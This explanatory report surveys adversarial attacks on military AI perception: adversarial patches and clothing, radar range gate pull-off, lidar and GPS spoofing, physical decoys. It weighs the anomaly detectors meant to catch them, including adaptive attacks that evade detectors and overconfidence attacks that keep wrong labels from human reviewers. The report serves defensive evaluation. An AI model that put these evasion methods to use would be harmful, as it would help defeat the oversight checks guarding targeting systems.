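DARPA's later program, SABER, attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions to find their weaknesses. DARPA announced it in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), which notes that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories. According to the program page, *SABER*, the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown."

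The plan is to test ground vehicles first and then drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026 (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Much of the work is therefore probably still to come.

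### From pedestrians to vehicles seen from the air

The APDE photographs show people, often at close range. A drone or satellite photographs a vehicle from much farther away, so a patch covers fewer pixels. Woo and Lee printed their roof patch on a sheet of about 119 by 84 centimeters. At a resolution of 10 centimeters per pixel, it would cover about 12 by 8 pixels. Fine texture would disappear, and a detector that relies on it would have little to measure. The attacker would also have to use coarser patterns, which would make the attack harder but the patch less conspicuous.

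Woo and Lee found that placement mattered too. In digital tests, strips laid around a car were the most effective and reduced its objectness score by 86%. In physical tests, the roof patch worked better because it stayed visible more consistently, and it reduced the score by 66% to 80%. An anomaly detector that examined only the vehicle could miss strips on the ground beside it.

Wang and colleagues tested patch defenses on cars seen from above, and the results were much worse than in APDE. With PAD and several other defenses, the average objectness score was 0.31 to 0.48 under a patch designed without knowledge of the defense and 0.14 to 0.30 under stronger patches. Jedi and SAC performed about as well as PAD. In one example, PAD masked only one of two patches, and the model still missed the car underneath the mask. Wang and colleagues suspect that patches were harder to distinguish when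 they were smooth or in cluttered areas, such as construction sites.

This test used only 63 images from one street camera. Low scores also do not always mean that the cars were unrecoverable. A model trained on the same street without a patch defense gave the cars an average score of only 0.14 under the stronger patch. Its average precision was still 0.95 out of 1, so it ranked the cars above almost everything else in the images. With a much lower threshold, it might have detected most of them. On a busier battlefield, though, the same threshold could produce many false boxes.

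Wang and colleagues' method, ARMOR, changes how the perception model is trained instead of searching for patches. They black out the background in some training images and put random patterns on the cars, so that the model learns to recognize a car despite a patch. With printed patches on real car roofs, the average score was 0.75, compared with 0.01 for the undefended model. But on motion-blurred images without patches, the model trained with ARMOR scored 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary training. ARMOR also raises no alarm, so the system would still need another component to alert a human to the attack.

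Poor image quality can help the attacker. In Kumar and Agarwal's tests on everyday photographs, adding random noise raised one patch attack's average success rate against a common network from 46% to 78%. The attack's success rates against newer transformer networks were about 11% or less, even with noise.

### Camouflage as a source of false alarms

Ordinary military camouflage shares some features with adversarial patches. A net covered in cloth strips has sharp, irregular texture and high entropy, and digital camouflage consists of small blocks with abrupt edges. A texture-based detector could flag either one, even if the pattern was not designed to fool a neural network. APDE contains no military camouflage, so its results can't be used to estimate how often this would happen.

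Suppose 400 of the 9,990 normal detections in the running example are vehicles under camouflage nets, and the anomaly detector flags a quarter of them. Those 100 false alarms, added to about 190 from the other normal detections, would raise the overall false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.9%. The rate would change whenever a camouflaged unit moved in or out of view.

An analyst searching for hidden launchers may still want to see these alarms. If a reviewer or checks on motion and context can distinguish camouflage nets from adversarial patches, the system could label them differently.

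Developers can reduce the false alarms by including camouflage in the normal training data, but the detector may then also accept patches that resemble camouflage. Woo and Lee cite earlier work by den Hollander and colleagues on patches as camouflage against aerial detection, so attackers already have published work to build on. The Pomeranian patch shows that a pattern can look natural and still get past most defenses, although it was a weaker attack than the more conspicuous patches.

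## Checking sensor inputs against physics, time and context

Patch detectors look for suspicious texture, so an enemy can evade them with a pattern that looks ordinary. Other anomaly detectors check whether the system's conclusion is physically plausible. Real objects move continuously, block light and radar waves, and tend to appear in certain surroundings. An enemy who forges one measurement therefore has to forge every measurement that depends on it, and keep them all consistent for as long as the system is collecting data.

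### Range and Doppler in radar

A radar measures an object's range from the time its echo takes to return. It measures how fast the object is approaching or receding from the Doppler shift, a change in the echo's frequency. A jammer on an aircraft can record the radar's pulse and send back a delayed copy, which creates a false target farther away than the aircraft.

This deception works best against a radar that is already tracking the aircraft and listens only during a short window, the range gate, around the expected echo. *AWSPNet* (2025) describes three phases. At first the false echo coincides with the real one, and the radar generally cannot tell them apart. The jammer then increases the delay, and the range gate follows the false echo because it is stronger. Finally the jammer switches off, leaving the radar with no target. Engineers call this range gate pull-off. Calatrava, Tang and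 Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, give the false range as

r_false(t) = r_true(t) + v(t − t₀)

where v is the pull-off speed and t₀ is the time when the attack starts.

Suppose an aircraft approaches at 200 m/s and its jammer uses a pull-off speed of 50 m/s. The false target then approaches at only 150 m/s. With a radar wavelength of 3 centimeters, an object approaching at speed u has a Doppler shift of 2u/0.03, which is 13,333 Hz at 200 m/s and 10,000 Hz at 150 m/s. If the jammer only delays its copies, they still have the aircraft's shift of 13,333 Hz. The radar then measures a Doppler shift that corresponds to 200 m/s and a range that shrinks at 150 m/s, a combination no real object can produce.

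A slower pull-off is harder to notice. If the radar measures range ten times a second with a typical error of 10 meters, four seconds of data give the rate of change to within about 1.3 m/s. That easily reveals a mismatch of 50 m/s but not one of 2 m/s. After ten seconds the error is about 0.3 m/s, so the smaller mismatch is also clear, and by then the jammer has moved the false target only 20 meters.

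A better jammer also lowers the frequency of its copies, in this case by 3,333 Hz. Calatrava and colleagues describe this combined attack as an option against radars that measure Doppler. Comparing range with Doppler therefore catches only jammers that forge one of the two. The radar can still check whether the motion is plausible. The false target starts at the aircraft's speed of 200 m/s, and slowing to 150 m/s within one second would take about 5 g, which is implausible for a transport aircraft.

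The real echo also remains. Once the two echoes separate, the nearer one is more likely to be real, because a jammer can easily delay a pulse but must predict the next one to make a false echo appear closer. *Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets* (2024) notes that radars can make that prediction impractical by varying their pulses. It also describes a tracker that detects pull-off attacks without losing accuracy when there is no jamming.

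### Whether an object moves like its label

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, which applies a similar idea to cameras. Something labeled "person" should also move like a person. PercepGuard takes the position, height and width of an object's box in successive frames (five are enough) and gives them to a small neural network. This network predicts the object's class from the boxes alone, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the perception model's label.

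The researchers tested it on dashcam video with five classes of road user, and the false-alarm rate was 5%. The attacker used patches to make the perception model label cars as people. In the adaptive attacks, the patches also changed the boxes from wide to tall. To counter this, they gave the network the camera car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, because a person cannot stay just ahead of a car at highway speed. The researchers tested this version in a driving simulator.

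| Video | Attack | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real, boxes only | Patch, not adaptive | 99.6–100% |
| Real, boxes only | Adaptive, smallest patch | 99% |
| Real, boxes only | Adaptive, largest patch | 86% |
| Real, boxes only | Adaptive, pattern over half the image | 42% |
| Simulated, with speeds | Adaptive, largest patch | 99% |
| Simulated, with speeds | Same, and falsifies the car's own speed | 85% |
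| Simulated, with speeds | Same, and falsifies both speeds | 73% |

The paper's summary gives a 5% false-alarm rate and a 99% detection rate against adaptive attacks, but these come from different tests. The 99% comes from the simulation, where the false-alarm rate was about 8%. The apparent improvement in detection from 86% to 99% also coincides with the switch from real to simulated video, so the speed data may not explain all of it. When the researchers trained the network in simulation and tested it on real video, the false-alarm rate rose to 17%. That is discouraging for armed forces that have little footage of enemy vehicles and would have to simulate it.

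For the road tests, Man and colleagues mounted a monitor on the back of a pickup truck, or projected images onto the truck, and followed it in a second vehicle with a dashcam. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, the truck displayed a picture of a person while both vehicles moved at 2 miles per hour, a plausible walking speed.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a rival defense, tested PercepGuard on 147 attacked sequences and reported a less favorable result, an F1 score of 0.781. F1 combines detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. With equal numbers of normal and attacked sequences, a 99% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would give an F1 of about 0.97.

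Motion checks are harder to use in military targeting because the system has to distinguish a launcher from a civilian truck, and both may use the same roads at the same speeds. Man and colleagues argue that cars, buses and trucks can share one "vehicle" category because they move similarly, which is reasonable if the aim is to avoid hitting pedestrians. In a targeting system, however, a patch that changes "launcher" to "truck" could pass the motion check without altering the boxes, and a patch that hides the launcher completely would leave no boxes to check.

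### Motion checks on drones that follow people

Drones that follow a person often maintain their distance by keeping the bounding box around the person the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) designed an umbrella pattern that makes the tracker draw a smaller box, so the drone flies closer until someone can catch it with a net gun or make it crash. In an adaptive version, the box keeps the proportions of a person and shrinks gradually.

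The researchers used recorded drone video to test both versions against PercepGuard and VOGUES, a later system that also checks body pose. The table gives the average alarm rate across four trackers.

| Check | Normal tracking | Plain umbrella | Attack, not adaptive | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | – | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard failed partly because its designers built it to catch wrong labels, whereas this attack keeps the correct label "person" and changes only the bounding box. The test also used the basic version, which doesn't use speed data.

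When Xie and colleagues tested VOGUES, it raised more alarms on a plain umbrella than on the adaptive attack, so its alarms would be of little use for telling an attacker from someone who is just carrying an umbrella. They had to rebuild part of VOGUES because its motion model was not public, so the original might have done better. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) reported in *VOGUES* that adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier work on trackers, but that is a smaller obstacle for an attacker with an umbrella, who can print a pattern as bold as they like.

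They also tested VisionGuard, which monitors whether the drone's own movement is smooth. In a simulated flight, it missed the attack at every threshold, even those at which normal tracking caused an alarm. Designing the pattern to evade PercepGuard or VOGUES lowered the attack's success rate by at most about 10 percentage points, and sometimes raised it.

### Whether successive frames agree

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) checks video for manipulation that changes from frame to frame. It estimates how each part of the picture has moved since an earlier frame, then shifts that frame's pixels to predict the current one. The perception model processes both the predicted and actual frames. If the boxes it draws around objects differ greatly between the two, AdvIT flags the current frame.

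The attacks in these tests were faint pixel changes, computed separately for each frame. AdvIT detected more than 95% of the manipulated frames. The detection rate hardly changed when an adaptive attacker also tried to fool the model on the predicted frames. AdvIT makes such attacks harder by adding random noise to its motion estimates.

The supplement to *AdvIT* gives AUROC values instead of a false-alarm rate at one threshold. For object detection with one earlier frame, AUROC fell from 0.983 to 0.835 when the largest allowed pixel change rose from 2 to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. Using five earlier frames raised the 0.835 to 0.95. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.835 would mean a false-alarm rate of about 60% at a 95% detection rate.

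Man and colleagues point out that printed patches are a more serious weakness. A patch on a truck moves with the truck, so the predicted frame also contains the patch, and the model can make the same mistake in both the predicted and actual frames.

*AD²* (2026) also compares cameras with overlapping views on a self-driving car. This should help against an attack that affects one camera, but several cameras can see the same printed pattern.

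A perception model can register smooth motion where there is none. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage pattern that affects the model differently from different angles. As a self-driving car approaches, the model's estimate of the camouflaged object's position shifts steadily, as if the object were moving, and the car brakes unnecessarily. The paper concludes that consistency checks reduce this vulnerability but do not eliminate it.

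### Whether laser beams stop where they should

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and represents the surroundings as a cloud of points. An attacker can fire laser pulses at the sensor to add points where there is no object. A few points can be enough to make the system detect a car that isn't there, because real cars also return few points when they are far away or partly hidden.

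A false car close to the sensor, with nothing in front of it, should look suspicious. CARLO, a defense from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), uses the fact that a real car blocks laser beams. It first counts how many points lie behind the supposed car, which takes about 5 milliseconds. If the result is unclear, it divides the car's box into small cells and calculates

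f = cells that laser beams passed through / all cells in the box.

A solid car blocks many of the beams, so f is fairly low. A false car made of scattered points leaves most of the box empty, so f is high. This second check takes about 100 milliseconds.

The experimenters placed false cars 5 to 8 meters ahead of the sensor. CARLO detected about 95% of them and reduced the attacks' success rate from over 95% to below 9.5%. At least 99.5% of its alarms were correct, and the false alarms were all triggered by real vehicles at least 40 meters away. The 99.5% figure comes from a test with a false car in every scene, so it does not measure how often CARLO raises false alarms in normal traffic.

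An adaptive attacker tried and failed to shrink the box to reduce the empty space in it. The attacker could only move or stretch the false points as a group, which hardly changed the box's size. An attacker who could place each point freely might do better.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reproduced CARLO and found that it protected only against false cars close in front of the sensor and was vulnerable to attacks that hide real objects. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) notes that both of CARLO's measures become unreliable for small objects, which contain few points and little space to analyze. It proposes checking for the "shadow" that a solid object casts in the point cloud, but the 2021 paper found that noise made the shadows hard to estimate.

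Another way to check lidar is to predict each object's position from its earlier movement and compare the prediction with what the lidar detects. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses this method and reports a detection success rate of 98% and a recall of 91% for false cars.

### Whether an object fits its scene

A stop sign usually stands at an intersection, near a crosswalk or a street name. If a patch makes the perception model read it as a speed-limit sign, the label no longer fits the surroundings. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents SCEME, a detector based on this observation and developed with the US Army Research Laboratory. SCEME compares each candidate box with other boxes on the same object, with nearby objects, with the background and with the whole scene.

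For each class, an autoencoder learns which combinations of appearance and surroundings are normal. If a stop sign is misclassified as a speed-limit sign, the autoencoder for speed-limit signs should reconstruct its surroundings poorly, which raises an alarm. On two standard photo datasets, AUROC was above 0.95 in most tests, though a detector with a score of 0.95 could still flag a quarter of normal inputs.

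Adaptive attacks were very effective against the context check. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) first changed the image enough to produce the wrong label. They then calculated which internal features would pass the autoencoder's check, and adjusted the image again to produce both the label and those features. In most cases, this fooled the perception model more than 85% of the time and evaded the context check more than 80% of the time. Evading the check physically is probably harder, because they could alter the whole digital image, while a launcher crew can only paint its vehicle and arrange a few objects nearby.

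Context checks also need enough in the scene to compare an object against, and a lone vehicle in a field offers little. When Man and colleagues tested SCEME on driving video, its performance varied with the number of objects in view. In war, real objects also turn up in unusual places, such as a launcher inside a barn, which could cause false alarms.

DARPA's GARD program funded work on several of these ideas. Intel (2020) announced that its team with Georgia Tech would use spatial, temporal and semantic coherence to improve object detection. More recently, *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues) combined several kinds of reasoning to detect wrong labels. Xie and colleagues expect that their method could evade PhySense too by imitating normal human behavior, but they did not test this.

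### When the platform's own position is false

A motion check requires data on the camera's own movement, which often comes from satellite navigation. In the PercepGuard road tests, the car's speed came from the dashcam's GPS receiver. A spoofer can transmit counterfeit satellite signals that give the platform a false position or speed.

The platform can compare its position from satellite navigation with the position estimated from its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. A sudden jump of 500 meters would be obvious, but a slow drift is harder to detect because the inertial estimate also drifts. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 meters after one minute. A spoofer who shifted the satellite-based position by less than that over the same minute could stay within the inertial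 sensors' normal error.

*The Ghost Navigator* (2025) presents an attack on self-driving cars that combine several sensors to find their position. Its scenarios include steady driving, accelerating from a standstill and turning. A false position can be dangerous for a surveillance drone even if the perception model works perfectly, because the drone may report a real launcher in the wrong place.

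### Three hard cases

A plywood launcher towed along a road by a truck is really moving, so its range and Doppler shift agree. It also blocks laser beams, looks consistent from one frame to the next, fits the scene, and moves like a truck. A sensitive radar could look for the tiny Doppler shifts caused by turning wheels or a vibrating engine, but the decoy has turning wheels too, and Calatrava and colleagues note that jammers can already forge such shifts. A light decoy might bounce more than a loaded launcher, but a detector would need footage of both to learn the difference.

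The launcher parked beside the trees is not moving, so the system can't check its motion. Radar recognition often has the same limitation, since Zhou and colleagues define the standard task as finding and classifying targets in single, static images. A drone can create relative motion by flying past. If it flies 100 meters sideways at an altitude of 1,000 meters, the top of a launcher 3 meters tall shifts by about 3 × 100/1,000 = 0.3 meters relative to the ground, or three pixels at 10 centimeters per pixel. Checking for this shift could expose a launcher painted on a flat sheet, but not a full-size plywood model, which would shift just like a real launcher.

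A damaged vehicle causes the opposite problem. A tank with a broken track may turn in circles, and a truck with a flat tire may move at walking pace. The perception model labels the vehicle correctly, but a motion check could raise an alarm because such vehicles don't normally move that way. Man and colleagues recommend passing such an alarm on as a warning, not as an instruction to ignore the object. If the system ignored the object, a tank crew could avoid detection by driving strangely.

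### Why real decoys pass

Consistency checks work best against false signals, such as a jammer's delayed echoes, laser points with no object behind them, or pixel changes that differ from frame to frame. They are less reliable when a pattern on a real object causes the system to mislabel it, because the object's motion and surroundings reveal the error only if they don't fit the false label. For example, the checks can easily catch a "person" label on the back of a fast truck, because people don't move that fast, but not a "truck" label on a launcher, which can move like a truck and appear in the same places.

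Testing whether an object obeys physics can't expose a physical decoy, because the decoy is a real launcher-shaped object and its measured range, speed and solidity are accurate. Only the label "launcher" is wrong. To correct it, a detector has to look for a property that real launchers have and the decoy lacks, such as engine heat, which is one reason to compare several spectral bands. An enemy can add a heater, but each extra property makes the decoy more expensive.

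## Attacks designed to get past the anomaly detector

An attacker can get past an anomaly detector with a good decoy or with an input manipulated specifically to evade the detector. Researchers call the second approach an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how the defense works. The attacker is limited only by the threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about what the attacker can know and change.

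To get past an anomaly detector, an attacker must make the perception model give the wrong answer while keeping the anomaly score below the alarm threshold. The second condition rules out some manipulated inputs, but the attacker needs only one that meets both. Even a CIFAR-10 photograph, at 32 by 32 pixels with three color channels, has 3,072 values to adjust, so there are usually many ways to produce a wrong label.

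The need to evade the anomaly detector is a serious obstacle for an attacker only if it conflicts with the need to fool the perception model. The two conflicted for some patch defenses in the APDE benchmark, where suppressing the texture or features that those defenses detect also weakened the patch.

### Ten detectors that failed

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten anomaly detectors from seven papers, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They considered attackers who knew nothing about the detector, those who knew its type and training method, and those who knew everything about it.

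Because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had expected, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detectors. One detector examined the classifier's internal features and caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

All ten detectors failed against a fully informed attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Attackers with only partial knowledge often succeeded too. In one test, the attacker trained a substitute for the defended system on separate data and designed the attack against it. The attack succeeded against the real system 98% of the time, with image changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

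Carlini and Wagner's argument against these detectors has four steps:

1. If manipulated images had an inherent property that natural images lack, an attacker could not remove it without ruining the attack.
2. Each anomaly detector measured a property that its developers expected manipulated images to have.
3. In every case, an informed attacker could produce images that fooled the classifier and passed the anomaly detector.
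4. Therefore none of these properties is inherent to manipulated images.

Carlini and Wagner's conclusion applies only to the properties they tested. Another property might still work, and they claim only that nobody had found one.

Some of the properties used to detect attacks had looked convincing because of accidents in the data. One anomaly detector caught attacks on handwritten digits because ordinary attacks slightly changed the border pixels, which are almost always black. An attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged. Another detector measured how closely an image's features resembled the training data, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of manipulated images scored as more typical than the originals.

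The most resistant anomaly detector that Carlini and Wagner attacked used dropout sampling and flagged images for which the network's outputs varied too much. It still caught 60% of the images from their first adaptive attack, but their second fooled it 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the second attack needed changes about five times as large as before, though people still could not see them.

A developer who stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly concluded that the anomaly detector was robust, which seems to be a common mistake. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes successful attacks on thirteen defenses whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated. A developer's report that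 their own adaptive attack failed, as with several patch and lidar defenses described earlier, is therefore only weak evidence of robustness.

Carlini and Wagner's attacker could adjust every pixel directly, which a launcher crew cannot do. But the crew does not have to keep its changes invisible, so its attack is not clearly easier to defend against.

### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting manipulated images is closely linked to labeling them correctly. Suppose a system labels an original image correctly and, if an attacker changes the image by a distance of up to ε, either flags the result or still labels it correctly. Then one can construct a classifier that never rejects an image and is correct for every change of up to ε/2.

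When the system accepts an image, this classifier copies its label. When the system flags an image, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the system accepts, and copies that label instead. The proof has three steps:

1. The search always finds something, because the original image is within ε/2 and the system accepts it.
2. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original.
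3. Within that distance, every image that the system accepts has the correct label, so the classifier's answer is correct.

The search would take far too much computation to be practical, but the theorem is still useful for checking claims about anomaly detectors. The reported results for one CIFAR-10 detector were equivalent to 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, meaning that it handled 75% of images correctly however an attacker changed them within that distance. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, but the best classifier at the time reached only 30% at that distance. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

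Tramèr doubts that unlimited computation explains the difference, although it could in principle, because the robustness of classifiers seems to be limited by training data rather than computing power, and his construction uses no additional data. So either the developers had made a breakthrough in classification without noticing or, much more likely, their claims were too strong, because most of them had tested only fixed attacks and other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

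The same check applies to the running example, in which the anomaly detector misses 5% of manipulated inputs and wrongly flags 2% of normal ones, and the perception model mislabels 5% of detections. Even if these errors never overlap, the system handles at least 88% of cases correctly. If it achieved this on CIFAR-10 against every possible change of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, that would imply a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier in 2021 reached about 79% at that level. A 95% detection rate is therefore doubtful as a guarantee against attackers who take the anomaly detector into account, though it is believable against attackers who ignore it.

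The theorem has important limits:

- It does not prove that robust detection is impossible or that any particular anomaly detector fails. Tramèr says explicitly that a surprising claim could be true.
- It concerns the worst possible attack. An anomaly detector can fall far short of that standard and still catch most of what an enemy actually tries.
- It does not cover adversarial patches. The proof needs a measure of distance in which two changes of ε/2 never add up to more than ε, and the usual measure of patch size does not have this property.
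- It leaves room for a real benefit, because detection can cover changes twice as large. Mathematically guaranteed defenses fit this pattern: a classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a system with a detector had 37% at 8/255.

### Clothes that defeated nine defenses

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether larger patches were harder to defend against, using FNC, a defense that limits the strength of a network's internal features. With a patch of the usual size, average precision at finding people was at least 53 out of 100 with FNC and 37 without it. When they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and designed it against FNC, the defense no longer helped. A patch of the same larger size that was not designed against FNC still left average precision above 60, so the attack needed both the extra size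 and a design aimed at FNC.

A person carrying a huge board would look odd, so the researchers printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers. They designed it against three versions of one perception model: an undefended version, one with FNC, and one with adversarial training, which adds manipulated images to the training data. Two actors then turned in circles 4 meters from a camera. The attack counted as a success in a frame if the model drew no box that both matched the person well and had a confidence above 50%.

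| Defense | Success of clothes designed against the undefended model | Success of clothes designed against all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| IDBD | 25% | 70% |
| UDF | 73% | 81% |
| LGS | 28% | 83% |
| Jedi | 79% | 88% |
| APE | 92% | 95% |
| SAC | 96% | 96% |
| NAPGuard | 96% | 96% |
| FNC | 95% | 98% |

IDBD searches for areas of high entropy, UDF adds a protective frame around the image, and APE looks for unusually strong internal features. Adversarial training, IDBD and LGS worked well against clothes designed to fool the undefended model. Clothes designed to fool three versions of the model at once overcame all nine defenses, including seven that the researchers had not used in the design. The results were the same with SAC or NAPGuard as with no defense, which suggests that these two rarely detected the clothing as a patch.

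The study was small, with only two actors, both between 178 and 188 centimeters tall. The percentages are all multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from only 128 frames. The attack was weakest from the side, where the camera saw less of the pattern. Against most defenses it also weakened with distance, but it still succeeded more than 20% of the time at every distance tested. In the physical tests, all nine defenses protected the same perception model, which the attacker knew.

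The experiment also measured only whether the model missed the person, not whether the system could have raised an alarm. A human reviewer might well notice such bold clothes. The effect of patch size is still relevant to military vehicles because a crew can paint an entire truck. However, a test on people at 4 meters cannot show how well that would work from the air.

### Making a wrong answer look certain

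An attacker can also prevent a handoff without changing the perception model's label. Suppose the model mistakes a launcher for a truck with 60% confidence, and the system refers anything below 95% to a human reviewer. If the attacker raises the confidence to 96%, the reviewer will not see the wrong label. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) calls this an overconfidence attack. An underconfidence attack lowers the confidence to create unnecessary referrals.

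In their experiments, attacks manipulated uncertainty more effectively when they did not also have to cause a wrong label. Overconfidence attacks are therefore especially useful on objects the model already gets wrong, such as a vehicle that was not in its training data.

Adversarial training offers some protection. During training, software repeatedly looks for the small change to each image that increases the model's error most, and the model then learns from the changed image. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, show why this tends to make a model underconfident. In their idealized analysis with two classes, the trained model's confidence is

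α = z − β(2z − 1)

where z is the true probability of the more likely class and β is how far an attacker can shift the model's probability. If z is 90% and β is 0.2, the model reports 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 74%. The attacker therefore starts from a lower confidence and has further to go to reach the threshold.

The researchers tested this on 23 adversarially trained models, using faint changes to digital images. Nearly all of the models were underconfident before the attack. Overconfidence attacks made 5 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models overconfident, all by 6 percentage points or less. They also made 4 of the 8 ImageNet models overconfident, by 12 to 28 points. The other 4, which used newer designs, remained slightly underconfident.

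The attacks also made unfamiliar objects harder to detect. The researchers mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from similar but unknown classes and used the models' uncertainty as the anomaly score. For five of six models, AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, worse than random guessing. In their earlier work on models without adversarial training, even small changes could give unfamiliar images lower uncertainty scores than any familiar image.

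This protection leads a system that refers uncertain cases to refer too many. In the two-class example, the system would refer a label that is right 90% of the time because the model's reported confidence is only 74%. Developers could recalibrate the model to prevent these referrals, but that would probably remove much of the margin that protects it. The protection may also be limited to the kinds of change used in training. In the clothing experiment, the adversarially trained model had been trained only on faint pixel changes, and clothes designed against that model alone defeated it 77% of the time.

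### How much a battlefield attacker knows

The attackers in most of these experiments knew the perception model, and often the defense too. An enemy in war rarely has that information. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US research organization RAND, concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

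Their experiments suggest that an attacker's lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle. They trained a simple network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs with 73% accuracy, then attacked it while varying how much the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the network's internal values | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
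| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

An attacker with none of this information trained a substitute network on different data, designed the attack against that, and still did most of the damage that an informed attacker could. The target network had no anomaly detector, however, and evading one without knowing how it works would probably be harder.

Physical conditions were a much bigger obstacle. The RAND team designed its patches with full knowledge of the perception models, and in digital tests the patches reduced detection to nearly zero. The team then attached printed patches to a Jeep, drove it through desert and dense foliage, and filmed it from a drone. The patches stopped working once the drone was above about 30 meters, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at realistic surveillance distances a patch might need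 to be as large as a football field.

They also calculate that, even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, the perception model would find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that the patch's failures are evenly spaced. Successive frames are not independent, so the failures would probably cluster, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

Radar gave a similar result in simulations. Small metal reflectors placed on vehicles reduced the model's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining on such images restored it to 56%. Retraining works well once somebody has noticed an attack, but according to the RAND study, the time needed to notice one varies greatly, depending on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

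RAND's conclusion is persuasive for a moving vehicle filmed from far away. It is less persuasive for drones that fly close to their targets, and it does not cover decoys, which RAND left for future work. Higher-resolution cameras could also help the attacker by making a patch visible from farther away.

Newer work has reduced how much an attacker needs to know. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a patch against two perception models and tested it on a third. The third model's mean average precision was 32% with this patch, compared with 52% to 57% with a plain white, gray or random-noise patch. This is a modest improvement over the best earlier patch they tested, which reduced it to 37%. They also tested printed patches outdoors but did not report success rates.

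*SAIPAS* (2025) presents an attack on radar that, unlike earlier attacks, does not require the attacker to know the angle from which the radar will view the target. The attacker still has to know the radar's technical specifications.

An enemy who recovers a drone with its perception model and anomaly detector on board, and can read its memory, has everything needed for a fully informed attack. To guard against stolen models, the RAND team tried training several models on separate parts of the data and keeping the spares in reserve. This made every model weaker, whether or not one was ever stolen. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, accuracy under an uninformed attack was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all of it.

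An enemy could also steal the model through a computer network. Cyber defense is the first line of defense against many adversarial attacks, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a US Air Force testing study. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that someone with access to an AI system will often find it more practical to attack its software or data than to compute a manipulated input.

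An enemy without access to the model can try to learn about it by probing it. Researchers have copied models by submitting many inputs and recording the answers, but *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of such attacks, found that they generally work better on handwritten digits than on more complex images. The enemy also can't see the labels that a surveillance network assigns. A crew can see only whether anyone attacks its vehicle, and a vehicle that isn't attacked may have fooled the system or gone unseen.

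Slow and unreliable probing could still be worthwhile, because a pattern that works can be reused. Suppose the anomaly detector in the running example misses 5% of manipulated inputs because one pattern in 20 reliably gets past it. An enemy who tried 20 patterns would, on average, have one that worked. If the enemy identified it and painted it on every vehicle, the detection rate would fall from 95% to almost zero. Regularly replacing or retraining the anomaly detector would give the enemy less time to find and use such a pattern.

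## Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

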